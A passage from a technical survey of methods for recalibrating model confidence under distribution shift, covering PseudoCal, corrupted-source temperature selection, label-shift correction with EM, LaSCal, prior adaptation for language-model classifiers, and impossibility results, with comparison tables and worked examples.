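If the model still answers "mug" for the blend of a mug and a lamp, the answer counts as right, and any other answer, including "lamp", counts as wrong.

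The *cluster assumption* links changes in prediction to real errors. It holds that images of the same class lie close together, so a model that has learned the structure of the data is usually right about images far from the boundary between two classes and often wrong about images near it. If adding 35% of another image changes the model's prediction, the original image was probably near the boundary, so the original prediction was more likely to be wrong than one that stays the same, whose image was probably far from the boundary.

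Hu and colleagues observe that right answers lower the fitted temperature and wrong answers raise it. They argue that two sets with the same numbers of right and wrong answers should therefore have similar temperatures. But the temperature also depends on the model's confidence scores. A model that gets 70 of 100 answers right needs a temperature of 2.6 if it scores them all at 0.9, but 1.6 if it scores them all at 0.8. The blends must therefore also receive confidence scores similar to those of real images. In a transfer from art to clip art, Hu and colleagues found that blends and real images had similar score distributions, for both right and wrong answers.

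The table shows average ECE in percent over six adaptation methods. DomainNet is a large collection of photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art.

| Dataset | Raw scores | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal | PseudoCal | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 17.05 | 9.53 | 17.09 | 10.30 | 5.20 | 2.21 |
| Office-31 | 11.28 | 10.28 | 15.43 | 7.04 | 5.16 | 2.47 |
| VisDA | 16.15 | 12.72 | 13.84 | 7.23 | 4.46 | 1.06 |
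| DomainNet | 12.60 | 9.23 | 8.76 | 17.72 | 2.81 | 1.25 |

PseudoCal also worked when some source classes were absent from the target. In that version of Office-Home, it reduced the average ECE from 14.8% to 6.2%. Neither paper compares PseudoCal with UTDC, and the networks in the two papers had very different raw errors, so the figures do not show which method is better.

PseudoCal depends on the model having learned something about the target. Hu and colleagues applied it at several points during training. It lowered the ECE from 11.7% to 6.0% when the model was 37% accurate, but raised it from 7.7% to 34.9% when the model was only 11% accurate. In a test on sketches with a fully trained model that was 22% accurate, the ECE fell only from 58.9% to 47.8%, while the oracle reached 5.9%. If a model places a whole group of images firmly in the wrong class, blending would seldom change those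 predictions, so PseudoCal would count most of them as right.

The mixing proportion also matters. The model changes too many predictions when the proportion is close to 50%, because the blends are ambiguous, and too few when it is close to 100%. Proportions between 60% and 80% worked best, and Hu and colleagues used 65% throughout. The proportion in effect sets the estimated error rate, and unlabeled images from a new domain do not show which proportion would be right there.

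Other ways of making labeled target data did worse than PseudoCal. Using the predicted labels without blending images counts every prediction as correct, which drives the temperature down. On one transfer between office datasets, this raised the ECE from 16.4% to 32.5%, and blending images with the same predicted label raised it to 19.3%, while PseudoCal lowered it to 4.4%.

These comparisons suggest why PseudoCal does not carry over directly to text. Averaging two images of the same size produces an image that still looks like both, but two questions cannot be averaged into a third question. One could average a language model's numerical representations of the two texts, but the closest equivalent for images, blending the network's internal features, did worse than no calibration in all nine of Hu and colleagues' tests. Joining the two questions end to end would make a new task with two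 answers. When answers are free text, there is also no fixed set of classes to use in choosing a pair with different predicted labels.

### Known class shares and corrupted source images

An earlier method, from *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs* (Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné, 2019), uses the known share of each class in place of the missing labels. It treats each target image as a partial example of every class. The predicted class gets a weight of 1, and every other class gets a weight that depends on the odds the model gives it. The method rescales these odds so that the total weights fit the known class shares, then chooses the temperature that minimizes the weighted log loss.

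They assume the class shares are the same as in the source. Without shift, their method lowered the log loss in all twelve combinations of model and dataset they tried, though always by less than temperature scaling with labels. On rotated, displaced and noisy images, its Brier score was lower than that of source temperature scaling and close to that of a temperature fitted on target labels. But class shares are a weak measure of accuracy. A model that mislabels 30 of 100 cats as dogs and 30 of 100 dogs as cats predicts equal shares, as a perfect model would.

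Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, instead corrupt labeled source images. Their method SAC pixelates held-out source images at five strengths and fits a separate temperature to each pixelated set and to the clean set. It then uses the temperature from the set on which the model's average confidence is closest to its average confidence on the target. About 100 target images are enough to estimate the target average. Their simpler method STS fits one temperature to all six sets together and needs no target images, much like the noise method of Tomani and colleagues.

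SAC assumes that if the model is equally confident on two sets of images, it is about equally accurate on them. This worked well for a network trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches, where SAC had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.7%, against 16.1% for source temperature scaling and 15.9% for STS. CPCS raised the ECE from 22.3% to 38.8%, and TransCal raised it to 52.2%.

On Office-Home, where the networks were adapted to the target, SAC's ECE averaged 14.3%, slightly worse than that of the raw scores. STS averaged 12.5% and TransCal 11.3%. For all three transfers from art, SAC's ECE was identical to that of source temperature scaling, which suggests that it selected the clean set each time. Adaptation had probably made the networks about as confident on the target as on clean source images, without making them as accurate.

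That last result disagrees with Penso and Goldberger's finding that TransCal did worse than source temperature scaling on the same dataset. Four papers report this comparison for networks adapted with CDAN or its close variant. The figures are average ECE in percent.

| Paper | Raw scores | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 27.9 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 15.6 |
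| Salvador and colleagues | 14.0 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 11.3 |
| Penso and Goldberger | 31.3 | 16.7 | 24.4 | 22.1 |
| Hu and colleagues | 14.6 | 7.9 | 19.3 | 11.3 |

CPCS did not improve on source temperature scaling in any of them, while TransCal did better than source temperature scaling in two and worse in two. The networks' raw errors again differ widely, and Penso and Goldberger also left out three pairs and used bins of equal size. A gain of a few points on one set of networks is therefore weak evidence that a method will help on another set.

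### A better-calibrated model as the reference

Developers usually train a *base* language model to predict text, then train it further to produce an *instruct* model that follows requests. The instruct model is often more accurate but more overconfident. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model as a reference for correcting the instruct model, which the paper calls the primary model. The method needs both models' answers and confidence on the same questions, but no labels.

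The correction is possible when the two models' probabilities contradict each other. In Kong and colleagues' example, two models predict whether an investment will double in value. The primary model gives a probability of 0.1 in half of cases (group A) and 0.7 in the other half (group B), so it expects 40% of the investments to double. The reference always gives 0.5. If the reference is calibrated, 50% of them will double, so the primary model cannot also be calibrated.

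Let a and b be the true rates in the two groups. A calibrated reference implies only that (a + b)/2 = 0.5. Many pairs satisfy this, and the method picks the pair closest to the primary model's own probabilities. With squared distance, that means adding 0.1 to each, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. The resulting fall in the Brier score is

½ · [(0.1 − a)² − (0.2 − a)² + (0.7 − b)² − (0.8 − b)²] = 0.1 · (a + b) − 0.09.

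Since a + b = 1, the Brier score falls by 0.01 whatever the values of a and b. Kong and colleagues prove more generally that if the reference is calibrated, moving to the nearest compatible probabilities lowers the expected loss by at least the distance moved. The distance must be measured in the way that matches the loss, which can be the Brier score, log loss or another proper scoring rule. They also prove that no correction can guarantee an improvement if some set of outcomes would make both models calibrated at once.

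Such an improvement may still leave a large error. If the true rate is 0.5 in both groups, the corrected probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 are each off by 0.3. The guarantee also depends heavily on the reference. In the example, the gain disappears if 45% of the investments double, and if only 40% do, the correction raises the Brier score by 0.01. Kong and colleagues prove that the loss still falls with an imperfect reference if its calibration error is small enough compared with the distance moved.

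For multiple-choice questions, the method rounds the confidence scores to steps of 0.01, counts how often each pair of scores from the two models occurs, and solves a convex optimisation problem to find the correction. Afterwards, only the primary model has to run. The table gives ECE in percent for models with about 8 billion parameters from three families. DACA is an earlier label-free method that fits a temperature by matching the two models' probabilities on questions where they give the same answer.

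| Model and test | Reference | Primary, raw | DACA | Kong and colleagues | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 3.05 | 12.69 | 9.85 | 3.48 | 4.26 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 6.11 | 13.55 | 6.31 | 6.38 | 2.66 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 2.08 | 25.26 | 4.53 | 13.40 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 3.63 | 20.97 | 7.40 | 10.54 | 4.71 |
| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 5.34 | 16.56 | 9.14 | 2.18 | 4.45 |
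| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 13.49 | 16.91 | 16.74 | 5.71 | 11.11 |

The method lowered the ECE in all six cases and left accuracy the same or slightly higher. It was much better than DACA in three cases, about equal in one and clearly worse in both Llama tests. Kong and colleagues attribute the Llama results to the base model, which gave low confidence to an unusually large share of questions and so constrained the primary model less. The correction worked well for Ministral on CommonsenseQA even though the reference was poorly calibrated, which the proof does not explain because it assumes a perfectly calibrated reference.

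The method is useful for a new domain because it needs no graded source answers and no relation between source and target inputs. One can run both models on the new questions and solve for the correction there. But the base model has to be calibrated on those questions, and one that is calibrated on the source can lose its calibration on the target for the same reasons as any other model. Kong and colleagues learned and tested each correction on separate questions from the same benchmark, where they could confirm that the base model was better calibrated. They suggest checking a new reference model on a small graded sample, which someone with no target labels does not have.

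### Agreement between sampled answers

A language model can also serve as its own reference if it answers each question twice. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) record whether the two answers agree and fit a rising step function that predicts agreement from the first answer's confidence score. If the second answer agrees in 70% of the cases where the first has a score near 0.9, the calibrator returns 0.7 for that score. One comparison is weak evidence about a single question, but averaging over many questions with similar scores gives the model's typical consistency at that score. Once the calibrator is fitted, each new question needs only one answer. Zollo and colleagues prove that the calibrated score approaches this consistency as the number of questions grows. Its calibration error with respect to correctness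 is at most the remaining mismatch plus the average gap between consistency and accuracy at each score. They report much better calibration across 36 combinations of reasoning models and tasks. They also report that, on questions that differed from those used for fitting, confidence scores trained to predict agreement were more robust than existing scores that were only recalibrated. In their tests, confidence taken from a base model was poorly calibrated, so a base model may be an unreliable reference for reasoning models. Comparing answers cannot detect errors that the model makes consistently, such as naming last year's leader every time.

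## Correcting for a change in how often answers are right

UTDC turns one estimate of target accuracy into an accuracy for every bin by assuming that the same ratio applies to all of them. Assuming label shift, where the label is "right" or "wrong", gives an exact rule instead. Under this assumption, the model is right less often in the target domain, but the distribution of scores among right answers stays the same, as does the distribution among wrong answers. The overall accuracy is then the only unknown, and it determines the corrected probability at every score.

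### The correction to the odds

Let π be the model's overall accuracy in a domain. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is right are

P(right | s) / P(wrong | s) = [P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] · [π / (1 − π)].

Under label shift, the first bracket is the same in both domains. Dividing the target odds by the source odds therefore leaves only the two accuracies:

target odds = r · source odds, where r = [πₜ / (1 − πₜ)] / [πₛ / (1 − πₛ)].

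Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on the source and 50% of the time on the target. The overall odds of a right answer fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so r is 1/4. A score of 0.8 that is calibrated on the source also has odds of 4:1, which r reduces to 1:1, giving a corrected probability of 0.5. A calibrated score of 0.95, with odds of 19:1, would become 0.83.

On the log-odds scale, the correction adds ln r to every calibrated score. It is Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an offset of ln r, which is −1.39 in the example.

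With more than two labels, the correction multiplies each label's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old share, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This can change which class an image classifier chooses, but when the labels are "right" and "wrong", it changes only the confidence.

### Finding the new accuracy without labels

The scores of the ungraded target answers can reveal πₜ, because under label shift they are a mixture of two known distributions. Take 1,000 graded source answers like those in the earlier example of average thresholded confidence (ATC). The model gives 800 of them a score of 0.9 and gets 720 of those right. It gives the other 200 a score of 0.4 and gets 80 right. So 90% of the right answers have the high score, but only 40% of the wrong ones do. In the target, 650 of 1,000 answers have the high score. This requires

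0.65 = 0.9 · πₜ + 0.4 · (1 − πₜ),

which gives πₜ = 0.5. The odds correction then turns 0.9 into 0.69 and 0.4 into 0.14. From the same counts, ATC estimated an accuracy of 65%.

This is the *confusion-matrix method*, which was already standard when *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) proposed an alternative. For K classes, it uses source data to tabulate how often the model predicts each class for inputs of each true class, then solves K equations for the K new class shares. It does not need calibrated scores because it only counts how often the model predicts each class.

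The method needs the scores to separate right answers from wrong ones. If 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones had the high score, a 2-point error in the share of high scores in the target domain would become a 20-point error in the estimated accuracy.

The alternative from Saerens and colleagues uses *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the target labels. It starts from probabilities that are calibrated on the source:

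1. Set the estimate of target accuracy to the source accuracy.
2. Correct the probability of every target answer with the odds formula, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and make that average the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The table follows the procedure on the 1,000 target answers.

| Round | Current estimate | 0.9 becomes | 0.4 becomes | New estimate |
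|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 72.5% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 0.86 | 0.31 | 66.3% |
| 3 | 66.3% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 61.7% |
| Limit | 50.0% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 50.0% |

The first new estimate is the average calibrated confidence on the target. Each later round raises the likelihood of the observed target scores under the estimate, and after eleven rounds the estimate is within one percentage point of 50%. The two methods agree here because the confusion matrix loses no information when there are only two scores.

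Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion matrix method on an artificial two-class problem, using a neural network trained on equal class shares. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method estimated 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, EM was closer for diabetes and breast cancer but not for liver disorders. For diabetes, correcting the network's outputs with EM raised its accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%, while correcting them with the true shares raised it to 78.3%. The tests did not measure calibration.

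They also gave a test for whether the shares have changed at all. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the likelihood of the target data under the new shares divided by its likelihood under the old ones. In the example this is 122, far above the 6.6 threshold for significance at the 1% level. However, a covariate shift that changed the mix of scores would also produce a significant result, so such a result does not show that label shift is the right explanation.

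### Why EM needs a calibrated model

The confusion-matrix method measures how confidence scores are distributed for right and wrong answers. EM infers these distributions from the model's probabilities, so if the model is overconfident, EM can estimate a change in accuracy that didn't happen.

Suppose nothing has changed between the domains, but the model gives 0.95 to the answers that are right 90% of the time. Its average score is 0.84, while its accuracy is 0.80. Because the average score is too high, EM raises its estimate of accuracy each round until it settles at 91%. The correction then makes the model more overconfident, turning 0.95 into 0.98 and 0.4 into 0.62, although the true accuracies are still 0.90 and 0.40.

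Starting EM from the average source score of 0.84 avoids this mistake, because the target average is the same and EM finds no change, but the scores remain overconfident. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that later work found this starting point gives better estimates than starting from the true source shares.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) prove in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* that if the model is calibrated on the source and its outputs are distributed differently for each label, only the true label shares maximise the expected likelihood, and the estimate converges to them as the target sample grows. For K classes, the whole list of probabilities has to be calibrated, which is much harder than calibrating the top score. When the only labels are "right" and "wrong", there is just one probability to calibrate,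 so ordinary calibration of the score is enough.

In their experiments on synthetic data and images, EM with a calibrated model had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower than the confusion-matrix method. They attribute the gap to information the confusion matrix discards by grouping outputs coarsely. They calibrated the model with bias-corrected temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature plus an offset for each class and is the same as Platt scaling when there are two labels.

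Zhang and colleagues try to weaken the calibration requirement. Their method counts the predicted classes among the most confident inputs, then goes through the rest from most to least confident, correcting each prediction with the class shares counted so far and adding it to the count. In their tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, it consistently estimated the shares better than EM. The method suits accurate classifiers whose most confident predictions are almost all correct. It would fail on the 1,000 target answers above because the 650 most confident would all count as "right", so the share of wrong answers would start at zero and the correction could never raise it.

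### Guarantees for bins, and uncertainty about the weights

The odds correction also works on groups of answers. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, divide the source examples into bins by score and measure the share of each label in each bin. They then multiply these shares by the label weights and rescale. When the label is whether an answer is right, the weights are πₜ/πₛ for right answers and (1 − πₜ)/(1 − πₛ) for wrong ones, or 0.625 and 2.5 in the example. Estimating one new accuracy is far easier than estimating a separate weight for every input, which correcting for covariate shift requires.

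They prove a bound on the remaining error. For a bin's accuracy, it comes to

target error ≤ 2κ · source error + (largest error in a weight) / (smallest weight),

where κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest nonzero one. Here κ is 4, so an error of 2 points in a bin's source accuracy could become 16 points on the target, and an error of 0.05 in a weight could add another 8. The actual effect is usually smaller. For the bin with a source accuracy of 90%, a small error grows about 2.4 times, while for the bin at 40% it shrinks by half. The correction is thus most sensitive to errors at the high scores, where users are most likely to act on an answer.

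In a simulation where the class shares changed from 50/50 to 20/80, the corrected bins were close to calibrated on the target and the uncorrected ones were not. Estimated weights worked almost as well as the true ones.

Small samples can leave the weights very uncertain. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, put a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and every predicted share in the target. They keep every weight vector consistent with some combination of values within those intervals. These vectors form a region defined by linear inequalities, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest possible value of each weight. If the intervals hold jointly with 95% probability, the region contains the true weights with at least that probability at any sample size.

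With a small dataset, this calculation may only narrow the target accuracy to a wide range. Suppose the four joint shares in the source example (right or wrong, with a high or low score) and the two target shares could each be off by up to 2 percentage points. The target accuracy could then be anywhere from 31% to 64%, and a source-calibrated score of 0.8 could be corrected to any probability in that range.

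Li and colleagues tested the regions on *conformal prediction*, which gives each input a set of labels meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, here 90%. With a single estimate of the weights, the sets contained the true label less than 90% of the time under extreme shifts. With the regions, they reached 90%, but the sets were larger. In a test on driving images, with Singapore as the source and Boston as the target, even sets built with the true class weights fell short of 90%, which suggests that the label shift assumption did not hold. The sets based on the regions still reached 90%, but only because their extra size offset some of the error, and this protection shrinks as the sample grows.

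### LaSCal

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, use label shift to estimate the calibration error on the target, then choose the temperature that makes the estimate smallest. Their labels are classes. To assess a predicted probability z for class c, they need the share of target inputs with that prediction that truly belong to c:

Pₜ(c | z) = w(c) · Pₛ(z, c) / Pₜ(z), where w(c) = Pₜ(c) / Pₛ(c).

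Graded source examples give Pₛ(z, c), how often class c and prediction z occur together, and ungraded target examples give Pₜ(z), how often prediction z occurs. The weight comes from a version of the confusion-matrix method that penalizes weights far from 1. In the example, the share of target answers scored 0.9 that are right is 0.625 × 0.72 / 0.65 = 0.69, the same as from the odds correction.

To fit the temperature, they divide the logits by a trial value, sort the predictions for each class into 15 bins, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the estimated share. They keep the temperature that gives the smallest squared gap, summed over the classes. The fit uses the target outputs and the weights, but no target labels.

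In their main tests, all classes were equally common in the target sets but not in the source sets. The Amazon data are reviews, which four language models from the BERT family classify by star rating, from one to five. iWildCam contains photographs from wildlife camera traps, and the two CIFAR sources have ten times as many examples of the most common class as of the rarest. EM here includes bias-corrected temperature scaling on the source. The table gives class-wise calibration error times 100, summed over the classes and averaged over four models, so the figures are not comparable with ECE percentages.

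| Dataset | Raw scores | Source temperature | CPCS | TransCal | EM | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 4.02 | 10.25 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam | 19.36 | 17.33 | 17.81 | 14.67 | 19.31 | 14.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 5.00 | 6.53 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 25.13 | 56.37 | 26.43 | 5.87 |

On the reviews, LaSCal nearly halved the error left by source temperature scaling, though EM did slightly better. When the reviews also came from new users, which changed the inputs as well as the class shares, LaSCal still beat source temperature scaling.

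The large gain on CIFAR-100 may be misleading. Popordanoska and colleagues note that LaSCal's temperature there was much higher than those of related methods, and suspect that the optimisation is the cause. Another possible reason is that a very high temperature gives each of the 100 classes a probability near 1%. In a target set with equal class shares, these probabilities have almost no class-wise calibration error, but they provide no information about any individual image.

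The estimator also needs a lot of data. On images of lymph-node tissue, it overestimated the error with 1,000 examples from each domain, and Popordanoska and colleagues suggest about 4,000 for an accurate estimate. It depends on good weights too. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) found in an earlier version of the work, *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, that the estimates improved when they used the true class shares.

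LaSCal's error estimate can be used for correctness, but its temperature cannot, because correcting for a fall in accuracy requires an offset. A temperature of 2.7 would correctly lower a score of 0.9 to 0.69, but it would also raise a score of 0.4 to 0.46, when the right value is 0.14.

### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify text by comparing the probabilities it gives to a few label names, such as "positive" and "negative". These probabilities often favour one name regardless of the text, because of the wording of the prompt or the examples in it. A batch of unlabeled texts can reveal this bias.

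In *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023) average the model's probabilities for each class over the batch and treat these averages as the model's built-in class shares. They divide each probability by the built-in share of its class, multiply by the share they expect in the task, and rescale the results to sum to 1. If a model gives "positive" an average probability of 0.7 and half the reviews are expected to be positive, a review at 0.7 moves to 0.5 and one at 0.8 moves to 0.63. An iterative version adjusts the correction until the average corrected probability of each class equals its expected share.

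Prior adaptation uses the same formula as Saerens and colleagues but solves for a different unknown. It takes the new class shares as given and estimates the model's bias, whereas EM takes the model's probabilities as correct and estimates the new shares. Prior adaptation therefore needs no graded source answers. If nothing is known about the shares, Estienne and colleagues assume that they are equal, which can be badly wrong. In one of their datasets, where the model sorts questions into six types by the kind of answer they require, only 2% of the questions are about abbreviations, but equal shares would imply 17%.

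The tests had GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, classify texts by sentiment, question type, news topic and encyclopedia category. A few dozen unlabeled texts were enough for the best results. The method made fewer errors than both the unadapted model and an earlier correction that measures the bias on empty inputs such as "N/A". It performed about as well as a calibrator fitted with labels.

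*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) also estimates the prompt's bias from a batch of inputs. The method outperformed earlier corrections across more than ten language and image tasks with PaLM 2 and the image–text model CLIP. In this line of work, "calibration" mainly means removing a bias to choose better labels. Both methods require a fixed list of options, so they could adjust the choice between "true" and "false" but not the confidence of a free-text answer.

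Afrin and Shihab more recently tested EM on correctness, using real scores from 12 language-model judges and a constructed label shift that reduced the share of right answers by 0.25. Platt scaling fitted on the source gave a Brier score of 0.233. Correcting it with the true shares of right and wrong answers lowered the score to 0.173, while using EM's estimates lowered it only to 0.214, about a third of the possible improvement. The judges' scores probably separated right from wrong answers too weakly for EM to estimate the shares better. The eight judges in the main part of the study had an average AUROC of 0.61 on real tasks.

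### When the assumption is wrong

Label shift conflicts with covariate shift. If the odds at every score fall to a quarter of what they were, the chance of a right answer changes for every input whose outcome was uncertain, but covariate shift requires that chance to stay the same. Both can hold only if the input determines whether the answer is right, or if nothing has changed.

The 1,000 target answers fit either assumption. In the simplest covariate shift, all answers with the same score are equally likely to be right.

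| Assumption | Accuracy at 0.9 | Accuracy at 0.4 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.90 | 0.40 | 72.5% |
| Label shift | 0.69 | 0.14 | 50.0% |

Under covariate shift, the source calibrator is already correct, and the label-shift correction would make it underconfident by 22.5 points on average. The uncorrected calibrator would be overconfident by the same amount under label shift. Either mistake adds 0.051 to the Brier score. When Afrin and Shihab applied the EM correction to transfers between real tasks, without an artificial label shift, the average Brier score was worse than with the raw scores.

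Unlabeled scores can sometimes rule out label shift. Under label shift, the target share of high scores in the example must lie between 40% (if every answer is wrong) and 90% (if every answer is right). A share of 95% would imply an accuracy of 110%. The check is stricter with more than two score levels, because a single accuracy must fit the frequency of every level. But passing the check is only weak evidence of label shift, since a covariate shift can produce the same frequencies.

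The cause of the shift is a better guide to whether it is label shift. Garg and colleagues associate label shift with labels that cause the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift with inputs that cause the labels. Here the label is whether the language model's answer is right, which does not cause anyone to ask a particular question, so a new topic or group of users gives little reason to expect label shift. Label shift is more plausible when someone has selected questions based on whether the model answered them correctly, as when test makers discard half of the questions it got right.

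## When the relation between confidence and correctness changes

Reweighting assumes that the chance of a right answer to each input stays the same. The label-shift correction assumes that the odds of a right answer change by the same factor for every input. According to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), however, almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of covariate, label and conditional shift.

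### Splitting the change in two

Let cₛ(x) and cₜ(x) be the chance that the model's answer to input x is right in the source and in the target. The change in accuracy at a given score is then the sum of two parts:

Eₜ[Y | S] − Eₛ[Y | S] = Σₓ [Pₜ(x | S) − Pₛ(x | S)] · cₛ(x) + Σₓ Pₜ(x | S) · [cₜ(x) − cₛ(x)].

The first sum measures the effect of a change in the mix of inputs that receive a given score, and exact importance weights correct for it. The second measures the effect of a change in how likely the model is to answer the same inputs correctly. The weights depend only on how often each input occurs, so they contain no information about the second sum.

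In the earlier example of easy and hard questions with a score of 0.8, suppose the easy questions are about common functions of a software library and the hard ones are about rare functions. The mix changes as before, but a new release of the library also changes how some rare functions work, so the model's answers about rare functions are now right 30% of the time.

| | Questions about common functions | Questions about rare functions | Accuracy at 0.8 |
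|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 75%, right 90% of the time | 25%, right 50% of the time | 0.80 |
| Target mix, source chances | 25%, right 90% of the time | 75%, right 50% of the time | 0.60 |
| Target | 25%, right 90% of the time | 75%, right 30% of the time | 0.45 |

Of the 35-point fall, 20 points come from the mix and 15 from the new release. With exact weights, the estimate would be 0.60, which is 15 points too high.

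The size of each part depends on the order of the calculation. If the chances change first, with the source mix still in place, the release accounts for only 5 points and the mix for 30. To avoid favouring either domain, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the chances on a shared mix proportional to Pₛ(x)·Pₜ(x) / (Pₛ(x) + Pₜ(x)). Here that mix is half common and half rare. The move from the source mix to the shared mix accounts for 10 points, the changed chances for 10, and the move from the shared mix to the target mix for 15. The order in the formula is more useful for recalibration, because the formula's second sum is exactly the error that remains even with perfect weights.

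The method of Cai and colleagues needs some target labels, so it explains a loss of performance after someone has measured it. They recommend reweighting or similar methods when the loss comes from shared inputs that have become more common in the target domain. If the chances have changed, they suggest collecting new labels or adding features. They compare the chances only on shared inputs because cₛ(x) is undefined for inputs that never occur in the source.

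### How the same input gets a different chance

One cause is a missing feature. Suppose the model's answers about rare functions work for 90% of users with the old release and 10% of users with the new one. Half of the source users have the old release, so the chance of a right answer is 0.5. In the target only a quarter have it, so the chance is 0.3. If u is the release, the chance given the question alone is

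c(x) = Σᵤ P(u | x) · c(x, u).

Here c(x, u) is the same in both domains and only P(u | x) has changed. If every prompt stated the release, the whole 35-point fall would be a change of mix, and exact weights would give 0.45, but the effective sample size for 400 source answers would be 138 instead of 171. Someone who recorded only the score would have to treat all 35 points as a conditional shift.

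Training features to look alike in both domains can also remove information needed for prediction. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that the usual guarantees for such features hold only for a fixed representation and ignore information lost in computing it. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct an example in which the features match and the source error is small, but adaptation fails because of conditional shift.

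The grading rule can also change. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Afrin and Shihab accept an answer if its word overlap with the best reference answer is at least 0.40. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, they require 0.60 unless the answer contains the reference text. An answer with an overlap of 0.5 could therefore be marked correct under the TruthfulQA rule but wrong under the SQuAD rule.

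A new prompt or a new version of the model changes both the answers and the scores, so the old graded records describe a different system. How much this harms calibration varies. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that a learned calibrator called CoCal kept an ECE between 0.092 and 0.119 when moved between three training stages of one model. On models trained to include reasoning about confidence in their output, CoCal helped at an early stage but less consistently later, probably because that training changes the models' internal representations more.

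Calibration can be harder to transfer to a new subject. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence probes that read a model's hidden states transferred between datasets requiring similar reasoning, but the gains in calibration were inconsistent between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

### Why unlabeled data cannot reveal the change

Afrin and Shihab prove that if the chance of a right answer can change freely, no method using graded source examples and ungraded target inputs and scores can guarantee calibration on the target. They measure calibration error as the average of |E[Y | g(S)] − g(S)|, which is ECE without bins. The proof needs two possible targets and a single input:

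1. In both targets, every example has the same input and the same score.
2. In target A, the answer is right with probability 1/4. In target B, it is right with probability 3/4.
3. The source data and the ungraded target data are identical in the two cases, so any method returns the same probability q in both.
4. The calibration error is |q − 1/4| in A and |q − 3/4| in B. The two errors add up to at least 1/2, the distance between 1/4 and 3/4.
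5. At least one of the errors is therefore 1/4 or more.

The best choice is q = 1/2, which gives an error of exactly 1/4 in both targets. More unlabeled data would not reduce this error, because the argument holds for any sample size. Overlap between the source and the targets would not reduce it either, because the argument still holds when the source consists of the same input, so that every importance weight is 1 and the domains look identical. With accuracies of 0 and 1 instead of 1/4 and 3/4, the same steps give a minimum error of 1/2.

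The result also holds for targets with varied questions, which are more realistic than a target with only one input. Afrin and Shihab show that calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. If overall accuracy on any set of target questions could be either 1/4 or 3/4, a method that sees only the unlabeled questions has the same average confidence in both cases. Its calibration error is therefore at least 1/4 in at least one of the two cases.

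*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), which introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), contains a related theorem. Even with complete knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible Pₜ(y | x). So no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift.

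### Equal scores and equal accuracy

Knowing the target accuracy would still not be enough to recalibrate the model. In Afrin and Shihab's second construction, the source and both targets have the same scores: 0.75 for half of the answers and 0.25 for the other half. These scores are calibrated on the source, so the source calibrator leaves them unchanged.

| | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
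| Accuracy at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy at 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In target B, the model is right more often when it is less confident. Methods such as UTDC, which adjust confidence scores using a single estimate of overall accuracy, would make the same correction in A and B even if that estimate were exact.

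Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would guarantee calibration but discard the ranking of answers by confidence. The Brier score would be 0.25 in both targets, compared with 0.19 for the right probabilities.

### Earlier impossibility theorems

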